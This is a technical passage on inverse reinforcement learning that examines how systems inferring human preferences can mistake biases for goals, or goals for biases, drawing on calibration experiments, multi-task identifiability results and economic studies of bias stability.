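"Best" is relative to the people in the training data. Suppose 100 of them order lunch exactly as Carol does. Eighty are impatient and value cake at 6 and salad at 10. The other twenty are patient, and at the counter they value cake at 6 and salad at 5. The network predicts 6 for cake and 9 for salad, so the assistant serves all of them salad at the counter. Each of the twenty loses 1 unit as a result, but each of the eighty would lose 4 units if it served cake. The assistant makes the right decision for the group but treats the twenty people's taste for cake as a bias, and more data would only make its estimate that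 80% are impatient more precise.

The training data thus supplies the prior over planners that Armstrong and Mindermann's Bayesian observer lacked. The opposite account, in which Carol hates both dishes and chooses badly, gets no weight unless the labelled examples include such people.

The theorem holds only under demanding conditions. The network must be able to represent the correct average, and training must find the best possible weights, which nobody can guarantee for a large network. The labelled states must cover every place that matters. Rewards must be continuous and total returns bounded. Above all, the people and goals in use must come from the same distribution as those in the training data.

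Schwarzer and colleagues compared the method with Algorithm 1 on the maze benchmark, giving it the person's full policy in 5,000 mazes with known rewards and using 2,000 more to choose the best version of the network. It matched or beat Algorithm 1 for all twelve simulated people and came close to the maximum score for each. They suggest that it succeeds because it doesn't have to approximate a planner with a network and then invert the result. That explanation fits the original experiment, where the approximation reduced performance more than the biases did. Training and testing used the same kinds of simulated people, so the comparison provides little evidence about how the method handles unfamiliar biases.

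The other experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In one task, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. The demonstrations showed the arm only gesturing towards the goal, without touching the object. A score of 1 means being at the goal throughout, and 0 means getting no closer than at the start. Robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.822, against 0.903 for robots trained on the true rewards. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or less, since copying the gesture does not move the object.

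In a simpler task, where the arm only had to reach a point, some demonstrations missed the goal in a consistent way, in the extreme case by going to its mirror image. The method handled these better than demonstrations full of random movements. When the rewards are known, a systematic error of any size is easy to correct because each wrong endpoint still corresponds to exactly one goal. Calibration can't recover the information that random movements destroy.

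### How much labelled data does it take?

Carol's token task needed only two answers because the researcher had already reduced her planner to one unknown number. A network with almost no built-in assumptions about planning needs far more data. Schwarzer and colleagues measured how much by varying the number of training tasks and the number of labelled states in each. In these tests, the arm circled the mirror image of the goal, and the network received ten demonstrations per task.

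| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching a point | Picking up and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 320 | 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True rewards | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

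For reaching, 80 tasks with 1,000 labels each already give 0.79. For picking up and placing, 80 tasks are too few even with 800,000 labels in total, while 320 tasks with 1,000 labels each do about as well as anything larger. (The scores for this task are uncertain by up to 0.09, so the dip from 0.77 to 0.71 means little.)

If the reward follows a formula, a computer can label any number of states, but a person has to perform each new task. A few hundred tasks at ten demonstrations each means thousands of demonstrations for a single robot skill. A researcher could collect that many from a group of people but could hardly do so from one person. Pooling the group's data makes the result an average over its members, as in the canteen example.

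Many of the tasks are needed because the network has to learn the whole shape of the reward. When Schwarzer and colleagues had the network predict only the goal's three coordinates and used a ready-made controller for the rest, 80 tasks were enough for scores of 0.93 and 0.76. But an engineer can do this only if they know in advance that three numbers can describe everything the person might want.

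Small errors in an inferred reward can also have large effects. When the labelled states did not cover everywhere a robot might go, the network sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places, and robots trained on those predictions went there. A variant that predicted the best action instead of the reward got worse more gradually as data became scarce. However, it requires someone who knows the best action in every labelled state, and it must be retrained from scratch on new data if the environment changes.

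### What if the calibration reward is incomplete?

In a simulation, the reward is known because a programmer wrote it, but a researcher studying people knows only what the participants were paid for, which may be only part of what they wanted.

Suppose Carol is perfectly patient, but she has to collect tomorrow's tokens from an office across town, and she dislikes the errand as much as losing 5 tokens. Ten tokens tomorrow are then worth 5 to her overall. As before, she takes 6 now over 10 tomorrow, and 10 tomorrow over 4 now. A researcher who counts only tokens again concludes that $d$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The bias model has absorbed Carol's dislike of errands. An assistant that corrects for her supposed impatience sends her across town for 10 tokens instead of letting her take 6 now, which leaves her worse off by the equivalent of 1 token. If she prefers cake at the counter, the assistant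 also stops her from having it.

The error follows a simple rule. Let $R$ be the reward that the researcher assumes in the calibration task, and $H$ everything else the person cares about there. The researcher looks for a planner $\hat p$ with

$$\hat p(R) = p(R + H),$$

where $p$ is the person's true planner. One planner that fits every calibration task adds $H$ to whatever reward it receives and then plans as the person does. Now take a new task where the person's true reward is $R'$. The researcher looks for a reward $\hat R$ with $\hat p(\hat R) = p(R')$, and finds

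$$\hat R = R' - H.$$

If $H$ is a dislike of effort, and effort matters in the new task too, the inferred reward is the true reward without that dislike. The predictions remain perfect in both tasks, as they did for the altered planners in the mazes. Supervised reward inference has the same weakness, because the network learns to reproduce the labels. If the labels leave out effort, a network with unlimited data learns to leave it out completely.

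A goal that is present only during calibration causes the opposite error, reverse absorption. Suppose Carol is as impatient as ever, but she wants the researcher to think well of her, and appearing patient is worth 6 units. Ten tokens tomorrow are then worth $5 + 6 = 11$, so she waits for them even when she could have 10 now. The researcher concludes that she is not impatient. The only remaining explanation for her lunches is that she really prefers cake at the counter, so the assistant serves it to her.

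Kőszegi and Rabin point out a similar difficulty with bets on one's own behaviour. A person who watches television three evenings out of four may bet that they will exercise. They could be overestimating their self-control, or using the bet to motivate themselves. Similarly, an investor who already owns shares may bet on a falling market because they would need the money more if it fell. Both people want money, but something else also affects their bets.

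A known reward may also expose a mistake without identifying its source, so the same mistake can support opposite advice. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics, would choose that now if she could, and then asks for them during labour. Her later choice is the one to respect if she had failed to imagine the pain, but her earlier choice is the one to respect if she gave in to a temptation she had wanted to resist.

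Varying the stakes can expose some hidden goals. If the tokens are doubled, Carol chooses between 12 now and 20 tomorrow. If she halves delayed rewards, 20 tomorrow is worth 10 to her and she takes the 12. If she is patient but dislikes the errand, 20 tomorrow is worth 15 and she waits. Large payments also help because they make any hidden motive of fixed size small by comparison. But this test assumes that the effect of impatience grows in proportion to the reward while the dislike of an errand does not. It would miss a hidden goal that grew with the stakes, such as a dislike of having a lot of money depend on one decision.

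### New people and new goals

Even with perfect labels, a calibrated system can fail on people unlike those it learned from. Suppose its training data comes entirely from robot arms that go to the mirror image of the goal, and then someone demonstrates by going straight to the goal. The recording is identical to a training example whose goal was on the opposite side, so the system infers that opposite goal with full confidence and cannot detect the error from the recording. Schwarzer and colleagues' theorem does not apply here, because it requires the behaviour in use to come from the training distribution.

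New goals are also a problem, even when the person plans as before. The network's prediction is an average over the rewards in its training data, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a reward absent from that data. A learned planner is more flexible because it can search for a reward that nobody in the calibration data had. But it still has to predict correctly how the person would behave with that reward. This can fail even when the person and the bias stay the same, as with the optimists in Ghosal and colleagues' grids.

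Calibrating on tasks with known rewards can lead a system to misread the graduate student who revises a paper until the last night. A university might calibrate the system by paying students to finish short assignments by a deadline and recording what they do. Working late and losing sleep would then nearly always go with the planning fallacy, because the assignments give students no reason to want anything more than to finish. A system trained on these records would attribute the graduate student's late nights to the planning fallacy too. It would have no example of a student who stayed up because the argument was not yet good enough. Adding one would be hard, because the researchers would first have to know how much that student values the quality of an argument.

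## Does it help to assume one planner for many tasks?

Calibration assumed that the researcher knew what Carol wanted in the token task and that she planned her lunches the way she planned for tokens. The second assumption may be useful without the first. An observer could watch her in many tasks and fit a single planner to all of them, while allowing her goals to differ between tasks. A planner fitted to only one task can encode that task's goal and still fit perfectly, but there is less room to encode any one goal when the same planner must fit a hundred tasks with different goals.

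Shah and colleagues' first assumption in their maze experiment was that the person "plans in the same way for sufficiently similar environments". They argued that the impossibility theorem allows absurd planners partly because it allows people to behave arbitrarily from one environment to the next. The assumption was not enough on its own in their mazes, where joint training failed unless the planner started out optimal. The reason depends on which false accounts of a person a shared planner excludes.

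### New goals and new canteens

Suppose Carol sometimes trains for a race. In those weeks a salad is worth 14 to her instead of 10, while cake is still worth 6. She still halves the salad's delayed benefit, but that leaves 7, which is more than 6, so she now takes the salad at the counter too. The observer knows which weeks are race weeks and allows her reward function to differ in them. The planner and the canteen stay the same.

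This rules out the indifferent planner. It ignores rewards, so it gives only one policy for this canteen and cannot account for someone choosing cake at the counter in ordinary weeks and salad in race weeks.

If Carol had changed canteens whenever she changed goals, her behavior would not have ruled out the indifferent planner. A planner takes both the world and the reward as input, so it can store one policy for the old canteen and another for the new one without using the reward. Each of the 8,000 mazes came with a single set of rewards, so even perfect data from all of them would have been consistent with a planner that ignored rewards completely.

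The race weeks don't rule out the greedy pair, because it can use a different reward function for each kind of week. To rule it out, we have to change the world while keeping Carol's goals fixed. Suppose the canteen now delivers cake the day after it is ordered at the counter. Carol halves both rewards, to 3 for cake and 5 for salad, and takes the salad. The greedy pair still has a reward of 1 for choosing cake at the counter, so it wrongly predicts cake. The account in which Carol is unbiased but likes cake better at the counter also fails, unless its reward function distinguishes cake eaten at once from cake eaten the next day.

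| Account of Carol | New goal, same canteen | Same goal, new canteen |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent pair | fails | fits |
| Greedy pair | fits | fails |
| Negated impatience | fits | fits |
| Impatience (true) | fits | fits |

An observer who varies both the goals and the worlds can therefore rule out two of the degenerate pairs. The negated account still passes both tests, as do many others.

### Relabelled goals fit any number of tasks

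The altered planners that survived when the walls of the mazes moved also survive when the goals differ from task to task. Let $D$ be Carol's true planner, let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be her true reward functions in $n$ tasks set in the worlds $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and let $\sigma$ be any reversible change to a reward function, or relabelling. The planner $D'(w, r) = D\big(w,\, \sigma^{-1}(r)\big)$ then fits every task with the relabelled rewards:

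$$D'\big(w_i,\, \sigma(r_i)\big) = D(w_i, r_i) = \pi_i.$$

The argument holds for any number of tasks. Each new task adds an equation, which the relabelled account satisfies as exactly as the true account does.

Negation is the relabelling $\sigma(r) = -r$. Another relabelling swaps the values of the two dishes. Under this swap, Carol supposedly values cake at 10 and salad at 6 in ordinary weeks, and cake at 14 and salad at 6 in race weeks, but mixes the dishes up when she plans. An assistant that believes this serves her cake every time, so she loses 8 units over two ordinary lunches and 16 over two lunches in a race week.

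Some relabellings are quite believable, unlike the mix-up theory. Let $H$ be something the person cares about in every task, and let $\sigma(r) = r - H$. The learned model then treats $H$ as a bias instead of a goal. The same error occurred in calibration with Carol's dislike of errands, but here it can occur without a mistaken label.

Suppose a system watches a driver on a thousand trips. The destinations differ, so the shared planner can't encode any one of them. But on every trip the driver also dislikes passing close to cyclists. The system can record this as a goal in a thousand reward functions, or record it once, in the planner, as a bias toward slowing down near bicycles. Both accounts predict the same driving, but under the second, a car that corrects for the supposed bias would pass cyclists without slowing down.

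More tasks can even make this kind of absorption worse. Suppose a constant concern has size 1 in each of $n$ tasks, and the system puts a share $h$ of it into the planner and the remaining $1-h$ into each task's own reward function. Ordinary weight decay, with equal penalties on everything, then minimises

$$h^2 + n(1-h)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad h = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The planner absorbs half the concern with one task, 90% with nine tasks and 99% with 99, because it is penalised for the concern only once, however many tasks there are. Shah and colleagues penalised the planner but not the rewards, which has the opposite effect. A concern that recurs in every task then tends to end up in the rewards, but so does a bias that recurs in every task and acts like a bonus for some action (reverse absorption).

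Assuming one planner for many tasks keeps the model of bias from absorbing goals that vary between tasks, such as where a driver is going. It does little or nothing to prevent this for goals the person always has, which may include the most important ones, such as staying alive or not hurting anybody.

### What breaks the relabelling?

Knowing a few of the rewards would help. If the researcher knows the true reward function $r_k$ in some task, only relabellings with $\sigma(r_k) = r_k$ remain possible. Negation changes every reward function except zero, so one known nonzero reward function excludes it. One fully known task also excludes any shift by a constant $H$.

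As with Carol's tokens, known rewards rule out the other relabellings only if we also assume something about how the planner treats rewards outside the calibration tasks. For instance, if we assume that $\sigma$ can only stretch, rotate, reflect, skew or shift the rewards, then reward functions made of $d$ numbers need $d + 1$ suitably varied known examples. That means three examples for cake and salad, and 197 for a maze of 14 by 14 squares, well below the 7,000 that Algorithm 1 received.

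Knowing roughly which goals are common can also help, because the observer can rule out a relabelling that gives the person an unlikely set of goals. For example, an observer who knows that people usually want to eat lunch can reject an account in which Carol dislikes all food. This kind of knowledge couldn't help in the mazes, because positive and negative rewards were roughly balanced there and negating all of them gave an equally believable set.

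The remaining option is to restrict the set of planners that the system considers. Relabelling works only if this set contains $D'$ whenever it contains $D$. For example, if the set contains only planners that discount delayed rewards by some factor and then pick the best option, the system cannot choose a negated planner.

### More environments help when the planner is known

A series of results shows that watching people in several environments does identify what they want. This appears to contradict the argument so far, but each result assumes something about the planner from the start.

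*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an experimenter who can design the environments and an agent that always acts optimally. Suppose there are 100 states. The experimenter pairs them up and builds an environment in which the agent, in either state of a pair, can stay put or move to the other. The agent's choice shows which state of the pair is better. Each environment eliminates half the candidates, so seven environments find the best state and seven more find the worst. Then, in each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best one otherwise. The experimenter adjusts each state's $\alpha$ in parallel, halving the uncertainty each time, and after another seven environments knows every state's value to within 1% of the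 range from worst to best. In general, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed.

After 21 environments, only the scale of the rewards and an added constant remain unknown. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity "representational" because it concerns only the units, and they call the ambiguity that further environments remove "experimental". In their test on mazes with rewards of up to 10, the best method that saw only one maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

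Suppose the same experimenter studies someone who pursues what they like least. This person stays in the worse state of every pair, so the experimenter mistakes the worst state for the best and infers a completely reversed reward function. More environments would only make the wrong values more precise. A subtler bias also leads to errors. If a person treats a 50% chance of reaching the best state as if it were 40%, a state whose true value is 0.4 will seem to them exactly as good as that gamble, and the experimenter will record its value as 0.5. Amin and Singh described two kinds of ambiguity, and Armstrong and Mindermann added their own as a third.

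Few experimenters can design a person's whole environment, but observing the person in two environments is often enough to identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for a person who chooses by the softmax rule with a known noise level. In a single environment, potential-based shaping can change the reward by one free number for each state without changing the person's policy. A second environment with a different discount rate, or different consequences for the same actions, changes how the future affects a choice but not the immediate reward. With 100 states and 4 actions, comparing the two policies gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns, one for each state in each environment. If the environments differ enough, only a constant added to every reward remains undetermined.

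The two policies can come from different people. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) studied several demonstrators who share a reward function but act in different environments. They showed that a computer can check whether two environments differ enough by building a matrix from them and calculating its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is one less than twice the number of states. On a grid of 100 squares, two demonstrators were enough, one whose moves went astray with probability 0.2 and another whose moves did so with probability 0.4.

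They also found a case in which no number of demonstrators is enough. If nobody can influence a changing part of the world, such as the weather, the observer cannot tell whether people enjoy it, because a bonus of 5 for every windy day would not change what anybody does. This ambiguity is usually harmless, since an assistant cannot influence the weather either. In a simulated grid with wind, four demonstrators did not determine the reward but were enough to find the best policy under any other pattern of wind.

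Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not follow their idealised model of choice. How much that matters depends on the bias. If the version of Bob who would rather not smoke is equally addicted wherever he goes, an observer who assumes softmax choice will conclude that he prefers smoking to abstaining, and every consistency check will pass, however many environments the observer sees him in. Observing people in many environments identifies only the sum of the reward and any constant bias that acts like a reward.

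Pooling data from many people has the same limit. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) want to predict, for example, how commuters with different tastes will travel after a train line closes. Each commuter uses only a small part of the network, so one person's data covers little of it. Their method represents everyone's behaviour as a mixture of a few shared patterns. One commuter's trips can then fill gaps in another's record, and the slow step of turning behaviour into rewards runs once per pattern instead of once per person. With 128 commuters or other agents, the method was up to 13 times faster than treating them separately. But it assumes that all of them are optimal apart from softmax noise, and that a certain average of the rewards in each state is known. If every commuter had the same irrational attachment to a familiar route, the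 method would treat it as something they all want.

Only one of these approaches drops the assumption that anybody plans well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several demonstrators who share a reward function but may all be poor at maximizing it. Someone has to supply an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. Each limit excludes some reward functions, and the system keeps those that satisfy all the limits. Under suitable conditions, the remaining set converges on the correct reward function even though no demonstrator is close to optimal.

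The observer's knowledge about the planner comes from the limits on each person's losses. Let cake be worth $c$ to Carol and salad $s$. Over two lunches she eats one of each, so she loses the difference between $c$ and $s$. If the observer knows that she loses at most 4, the two dishes differ by at most 4, but either could be the better one. Now add a colleague with the same tastes who always eats salad. If this colleague loses at most 1 over two lunches, cake can be better than salad by at most half a unit. If the colleague's limit is 8 instead, the observer learns nothing new from the same lunches. Kim and colleagues assume that the limits never exclude the true reward. To set the limits well, somebody has to judge how successful each person is by a standard that nobody has measured yet.

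### Do people have the same biases everywhere?

Shah and colleagues called their own assumption of one bias across many tasks "very strong". They found it reasonable that people plan in the same way for variations of one task, but thought people likely have different biases for different tasks, because they may use rules of thumb suited to a particular domain. Economists have tested the assumption on real people, usually by measuring someone's attitudes to risk, delay or loss in one setting and checking whether those attitudes predict the person's choices in another.

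*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (Aguiar, 2026) reports the broadest of the recent tests, using answers that Chapman and colleagues (2023) collected from 1,000 American adults. Each participant filled in 26 price lists for real money. Each row of a price list offers a choice between two options, such as a sure payment and a lottery, and one option improves from row to row. The row at which someone switches shows how they value the options. The lists covered eight domains, including known risks, unknown risks, delayed payments, losses, and dividing money with another person.

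Aguiar took 100 of these people, hid each person's answers in one domain, and had a pretrained model predict them from the same person's answers in the other seven. The model was also given personal details and, as examples, 100 other participants' answers to the hidden lists. Its predictions missed the true switching row by 3.5 rows on average. Guessing the population's median row for everyone missed by 4.3, so the other domains reduced the error by 17%. When Aguiar scrambled the visible answers so that each person's record mixed the choices of several people, the model's error rose to 4.5 rows, worse than guessing the median, so something about a person does carry over from one domain to another.

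It is much less than what carries over between similar tasks. The table compares two larger analyses that covered all 1,000 people.

| What the model could not see | Error of the median guess (rows) | Error of the model (rows) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 4.10 | 2.19 | 47% |
| A whole domain | 4.06 | 3.46 | 15% |

When only one list was hidden, the model could usually use the person's answers to related lists in the same domain. Hiding those too removed about two thirds of the improvement. The model still did better than the median in seven of the eight domains, including risk and losses. The exception was time discounting, the domain of Carol's bias. This is weak evidence that patience is unrelated to everything else, because people's answers in that domain were close together, which makes the median hard to beat. The time lists also involved only payments, so they don't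 show whether someone who is impatient for money is impatient about food.

Even the successful predictions do not show that people have one planner. A participant who tends to switch about halfway down any list would be predictable across all eight domains without having a common attitude to risk, delay and loss. Aguiar also fitted a stricter model, which applies a single valuation rule to every domain. It ranked the 66 correlations among 12 measures of behaviour almost correctly (rank correlation 0.94) but overstated their average strength, which means people were less uniform than a single rule implied.

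People's attitudes to risk also seem to vary between insurance and investment decisions. A deductible is the part of an insurance claim that the household pays itself, and households that dislike risk pay extra to keep it low. According to *Pure Risk* (2026), a theoretical paper on attitudes to risk, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum found in 2011 that households were more averse to risk when choosing deductibles for home insurance than for car insurance. In 2012 Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues found that people's attitudes also differed between domains such as health insurance and retirement investments.

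The households may have one planner for houses and another for cars, or they may have one planner and different rewards, with a loss at home mattering more to them than a loss of the same size on the road. *Pure Risk* notes that empirical studies typically do not identify utility and risk attitude separately, and proposes a test that keeps the value of certain outcomes fixed. Assuming a shared planner was meant to help separate the planner from the rewards, but testing whether people have one requires the same separation.

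Biases can also change with the person who benefits. *I Choose For You* (2026) compared participants' choices about their own consumption with their choices for somebody else. People who took risks for themselves were no more likely to take them for the other person. Their patience when choosing for themselves was also unrelated to their patience when choosing for the other person, although they were not consistently more patient in either case. An assistant that learned a parent's biases from the parent's own lunches might therefore have little basis for correcting what the parent buys for the children.

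The overall quality of a person's decisions may be only weakly stable across tasks and over time. The reliability parameter $\beta$ in the softmax formula measures something like this quality. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) examined scores for how nearly a person's choices fit some fixed set of preferences. In an experiment, people's scores for decisions about sharing with others and decisions about food had a correlation of 0.25. In supermarket records of 822 shoppers, the correlations between different categories of food were 0.17, 0.10 and −0.05. For 938 shoppers, the correlations between scores from different periods were only 0.11 to 0.19. Noise in the scores lowers these correlations, and supermarket records are noisy, so the underlying trait may be more stable than the correlations suggest. But a system that has to estimate $\beta$ from the same records faces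 the same noise.

### What a wrong shared bias costs

Suppose the token task correctly shows that Carol halves the value of delayed payments, but for food she multiplies delayed rewards by a factor $d$ that may be different. An assistant infers the value of salads from her choices at the counter, assuming that she halves their delayed rewards too. Its estimate for each salad is then $d/0.5$ times the true value.

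If $d = 0.8$, a salad worth 5 looks to the assistant as if it were worth 8. The assistant serves it in place of a cake worth 6, and Carol loses 1 unit. It makes this mistake whenever the salad is worth between 62.5% and 100% as much as the cake. An assistant that made no correction would wrongly serve the cake when the salad is worth between 100% and 125% as much. That range is smaller, so here the correction does more harm than good. It helps only if $d$ is below about 0.71, the point at which the two assistants misjudge the salad by the same ratio. Correcting for a bias found in one task can therefore make the assistant worse at another, even if the researcher has measured the bias perfectly.

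A more cautious system would treat a person's bias in one domain as evidence about their bias in another, weighted by how strongly the two are correlated. If the correlation is $\rho$ and someone's bias is $z$ standard deviations above average in the first domain, the usual best linear guess for the second is $\rho z$. Using a fully shared planner amounts to assuming that $\rho = 1$. With $\rho = 0.25$, roughly the figure for consistency in sharing and food decisions, the best guess for someone 2 standard deviations above average in one domain is half a standard deviation above average in the other. The uncertainty would still be 97% of what it is for a stranger. We would then learn little about Carol's lunches from calibrating on tokens, beyond what we could infer from the average person's lunches.

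Loosening the assumption to let the planner differ between domains means that each domain's planner can again absorb goals that occur only there. Sharing a planner rules out false explanations of behavior to the extent that the same planner has to fit different goals.

Aguiar's results suggest sharing a planner only among closely related tasks, where people's choices in one task best predict their choices in another. But tasks similar enough to share biases usually share many goals too. For example, a thousand trips by one driver could reveal a stable bias, such as always underestimating the traffic. The driver's concern for cyclists also stays the same across those trips, so a shared planner could absorb it along with the bias.

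## Can limits on the bias model keep goals out of it?

Restricting the bias model makes absorption less likely, but it makes reverse absorption, in which a bias is mistaken for a goal, more likely. Consider a planner fitted to a thousand car trips by a driver who slows down near bicycles out of concern for cyclists. A neural network planner can represent the slowing as a habit, and so record the concern as a bias. A planner whose only adjustable parameter is impatience can't represent a habit specific to bicycles, so the concern has to go into the reward function, where it belongs. But if the slowing really is a bias, perhaps a reflex left over from an accident, the restricted planner can't represent that either, and the system wrongly concludes that the driver likes passing bicycles slowly.

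### How much can a single number absorb?

Suppose Carol takes cake at the counter 73% of the time, which puts cake one unit ahead by the softmax formula with $\beta = 1$. The observer knows that cake is worth 6 to her, and assumes that she multiplies the delayed benefit $s$ of salad by some number $d$ between 0 and 1. Then

$$6 - d\,s = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{5}{d}.$$

If she is perfectly patient, salad is worth 5 to her. If she halves delayed rewards, it is worth 10, and if she quarters them, it is worth 20. All three accounts fit her choices exactly. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) proves a general version of this. If we fix the value of one action in each state, then for any numbers we pick for a person's impatience, exactly one reward function reproduces the behaviour. So even a tiny bias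 model can absorb a goal, as long as the reward function can be adjusted to compensate.

The limit does make the error much smaller. No value of $d$ makes salad worth less than nothing, so the limit rules out the accounts in which Carol hates her lunch or wants nothing at all. The remaining accounts lie along a single line, and one more fact about her patience is enough to pick one, whereas a network with thousands of weights can go wrong in thousands of directions at once.

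Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman took this route when they built false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting into a planner without fixing their strength. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, extended the idea to a catalogue of biases. They modeled each bias by changing one part of the equation that a perfect planner uses to value a situation, and used one number to set the bias's strength.

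| Part of the calculation | Resulting bias | What the number controls |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Random errors | How reliably the person picks the better action |
| Chances of each outcome | Illusion of control | How far the person treats a random world as predictable |
| Chances of each outcome | Optimism or pessimism | How far good outcomes seem likelier than they are |
| Size of each reward | Loss aversion | How much more losses count than gains |
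| Adding up rewards over time | Attention to peaks | How far the most intense moment replaces the total |
| Weight of later rewards | Short-sightedness | How many steps ahead the person looks, or how steeply they discount |

In the optimism model, for instance, the person multiplies the true chance of each outcome by $e^{\omega v}$, where $v$ is the outcome's value, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a fair coin pays 1 unit on heads and nothing on tails, the person believes the chance of heads is 73% when $\omega = 1$, 50% when $\omega = 0$, and 27% when $\omega = -1$.

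Bob's addiction is not in the table. It strengthens his urge to take one particular action, and none of these numbers can represent that. A system limited to the table could infer that he ignores the later harm of smoking, which may be partly true, but it would still have to conclude that he values the cigarette itself.

### Limited foresight

People plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and that number depends on the situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a restriction on the planner. The method trains several planners that optimize the same reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, using a learned estimate for all later rewards. After the planners and the reward function are fixed, a second network learns how much weight to give each planner in each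 state.

The method was tested on people in two computer tasks. In one, 52 participants crossed a road on foot, and the planners looked 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead. In the other, 47 participants overtook cars on a highway, and the planners looked between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead. On episodes held back from training, the method predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. For the drivers, it predicted 71.8%, compared with 62.9% for the standard method.

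Every planner in the mixture seeks the same reward, so no set of weights can produce a person who pursues what they dislike. But letting foresight vary with the state gives the bias model back some of its freedom to absorb goals. For example, a pedestrian might step out in front of an approaching car only at marked crossings, because they care about asserting their right of way. The system can fit this behavior by assigning the pedestrian two steps of foresight at crossings and ten elsewhere. An assistant that corrected for the supposed short-sightedness would hold the pedestrian back at every crossing.

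Better predictions do not rule out that the bias model absorbed the person's goals, since in the mazes the most accurate predictions came with worthless inferred rewards. Stronger evidence is that the new method's reward function agreed with the standard method's. This suggests that the extra flexibility improved the predictions without changing the inferred goals much. But if the standard method mistook a bias for a goal, the new method probably did too.

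Kim, Jeong and colleagues also found that inferred foresight correlated with participants' own reports of anxiety and impulsivity. They take this as a sign that the measure captures something about the person, and it may well do so. But an anxious pedestrian might look a different distance ahead or might care more about not being hit. A model that explains differences between people mainly by how far they look ahead could record that greater concern as a difference in foresight.

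### Limited attention

A driver who skids on a patch of ice may have been willing to take the risk or may not have noticed the ice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who plan perfectly for a simplified picture of the road that contains only some of the objects on it. The probability that a driver in state $s$ uses the picture with the set of objects $C$ is

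$$P(C \mid s) \;\propto\; e^{\,V(s,\pi_C)\,-\,|C|\,+\,H_\lambda(s,C)}.$$

The first term is how well a plan based on that picture would actually turn out. The second is a penalty of one unit for each object the driver keeps in mind. The third represents the driver's habits of attention, and the numbers $\lambda$ set how strong these habits are. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California might tend to overlook ice.

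Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits in a simple grid world. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, hitting a traffic cone subtracted 10, and hitting a parked car subtracted 100 and ended the trip. They then tried to recover each driver's habits from 125 trips. A tendency to overlook cones was easier to recover than a tendency to overlook parked cars.

The formula explains why. Suppose that a driver who overlooks a certain parked car will hit it and lose 200 points, the penalty plus the missed goal. A habit of $-20$ or even $-120$ against noticing parked cars is too weak to matter next to 200, so drivers with either habit notice the car practically every time and their trips look the same. If overlooking a cone loses the driver 10 points, a driver with a habit of $-5$ notices it 98% of the time, while a driver with a habit of $-15$ notices it about 0.2% of the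 time. Behaviour therefore reveals a bias best when giving in to it loses few points. The hidden biases do no damage as long as the driver keeps compensating for them, but nobody could tell from the trips which driver would be the first to miss a parked car when tired.

Banerjee and colleagues gave the program the true rewards, so their experiment is a form of known-reward calibration. When the rewards are also unknown, the attention model can absorb goals one object at a time. A driver who never notices cones drives the same way as one who notices them and does not mind hitting them. Ice is less ambiguous because it carries no penalty of its own. A driver who crosses it has either overlooked it or does not mind hitting what is beside it. Dry roads help distinguish the two, because a driver who does not mind hitting parked cars will also drive into one there when that is the shortest way.

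### How accurate are the person's beliefs?

In a person's choices, optimism about what an action will achieve looks just like a strong desire for the result. A commuter keeps trying a shortcut through a gated yard and finds the gate open on 5 of 20 attempts. Their choices between this route and others show that an attempt is worth 5 units to them. They may know that the gate is open a quarter of the time and value getting through at 20, or they may think it is open half the time and value getting through at 10.

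Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer rewards and beliefs together, and break such ties with a prior in favour of accurate beliefs. If $\hat P$ is the person's supposed picture of the world, its prior probability is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\lambda \sum \log \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\Big),$$

where the sum runs over everything that actually happened in the data. Beliefs that would have predicted those events well get a high prior probability, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the system insists on accuracy.

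For the commuter, the belief in a 25% chance fits the 20 attempts better than the belief in a 50% chance. The odds in its favour are about 14 to 1 with $\lambda = 1$, nearly half a million to one with $\lambda = 5$, and even with $\lambda = 0$. The commuter's choices are equally consistent with both accounts, so they can't be used to tell which $\lambda$ is right. If the commuter is in fact too optimistic, a high $\lambda$ leads the system to infer that getting through is worth 20. An assistant would then recommend the shortcut, which it values at 5 per attempt, over a main road worth 4, even though an attempt is worth only 2.5 by the commuter's own standards.

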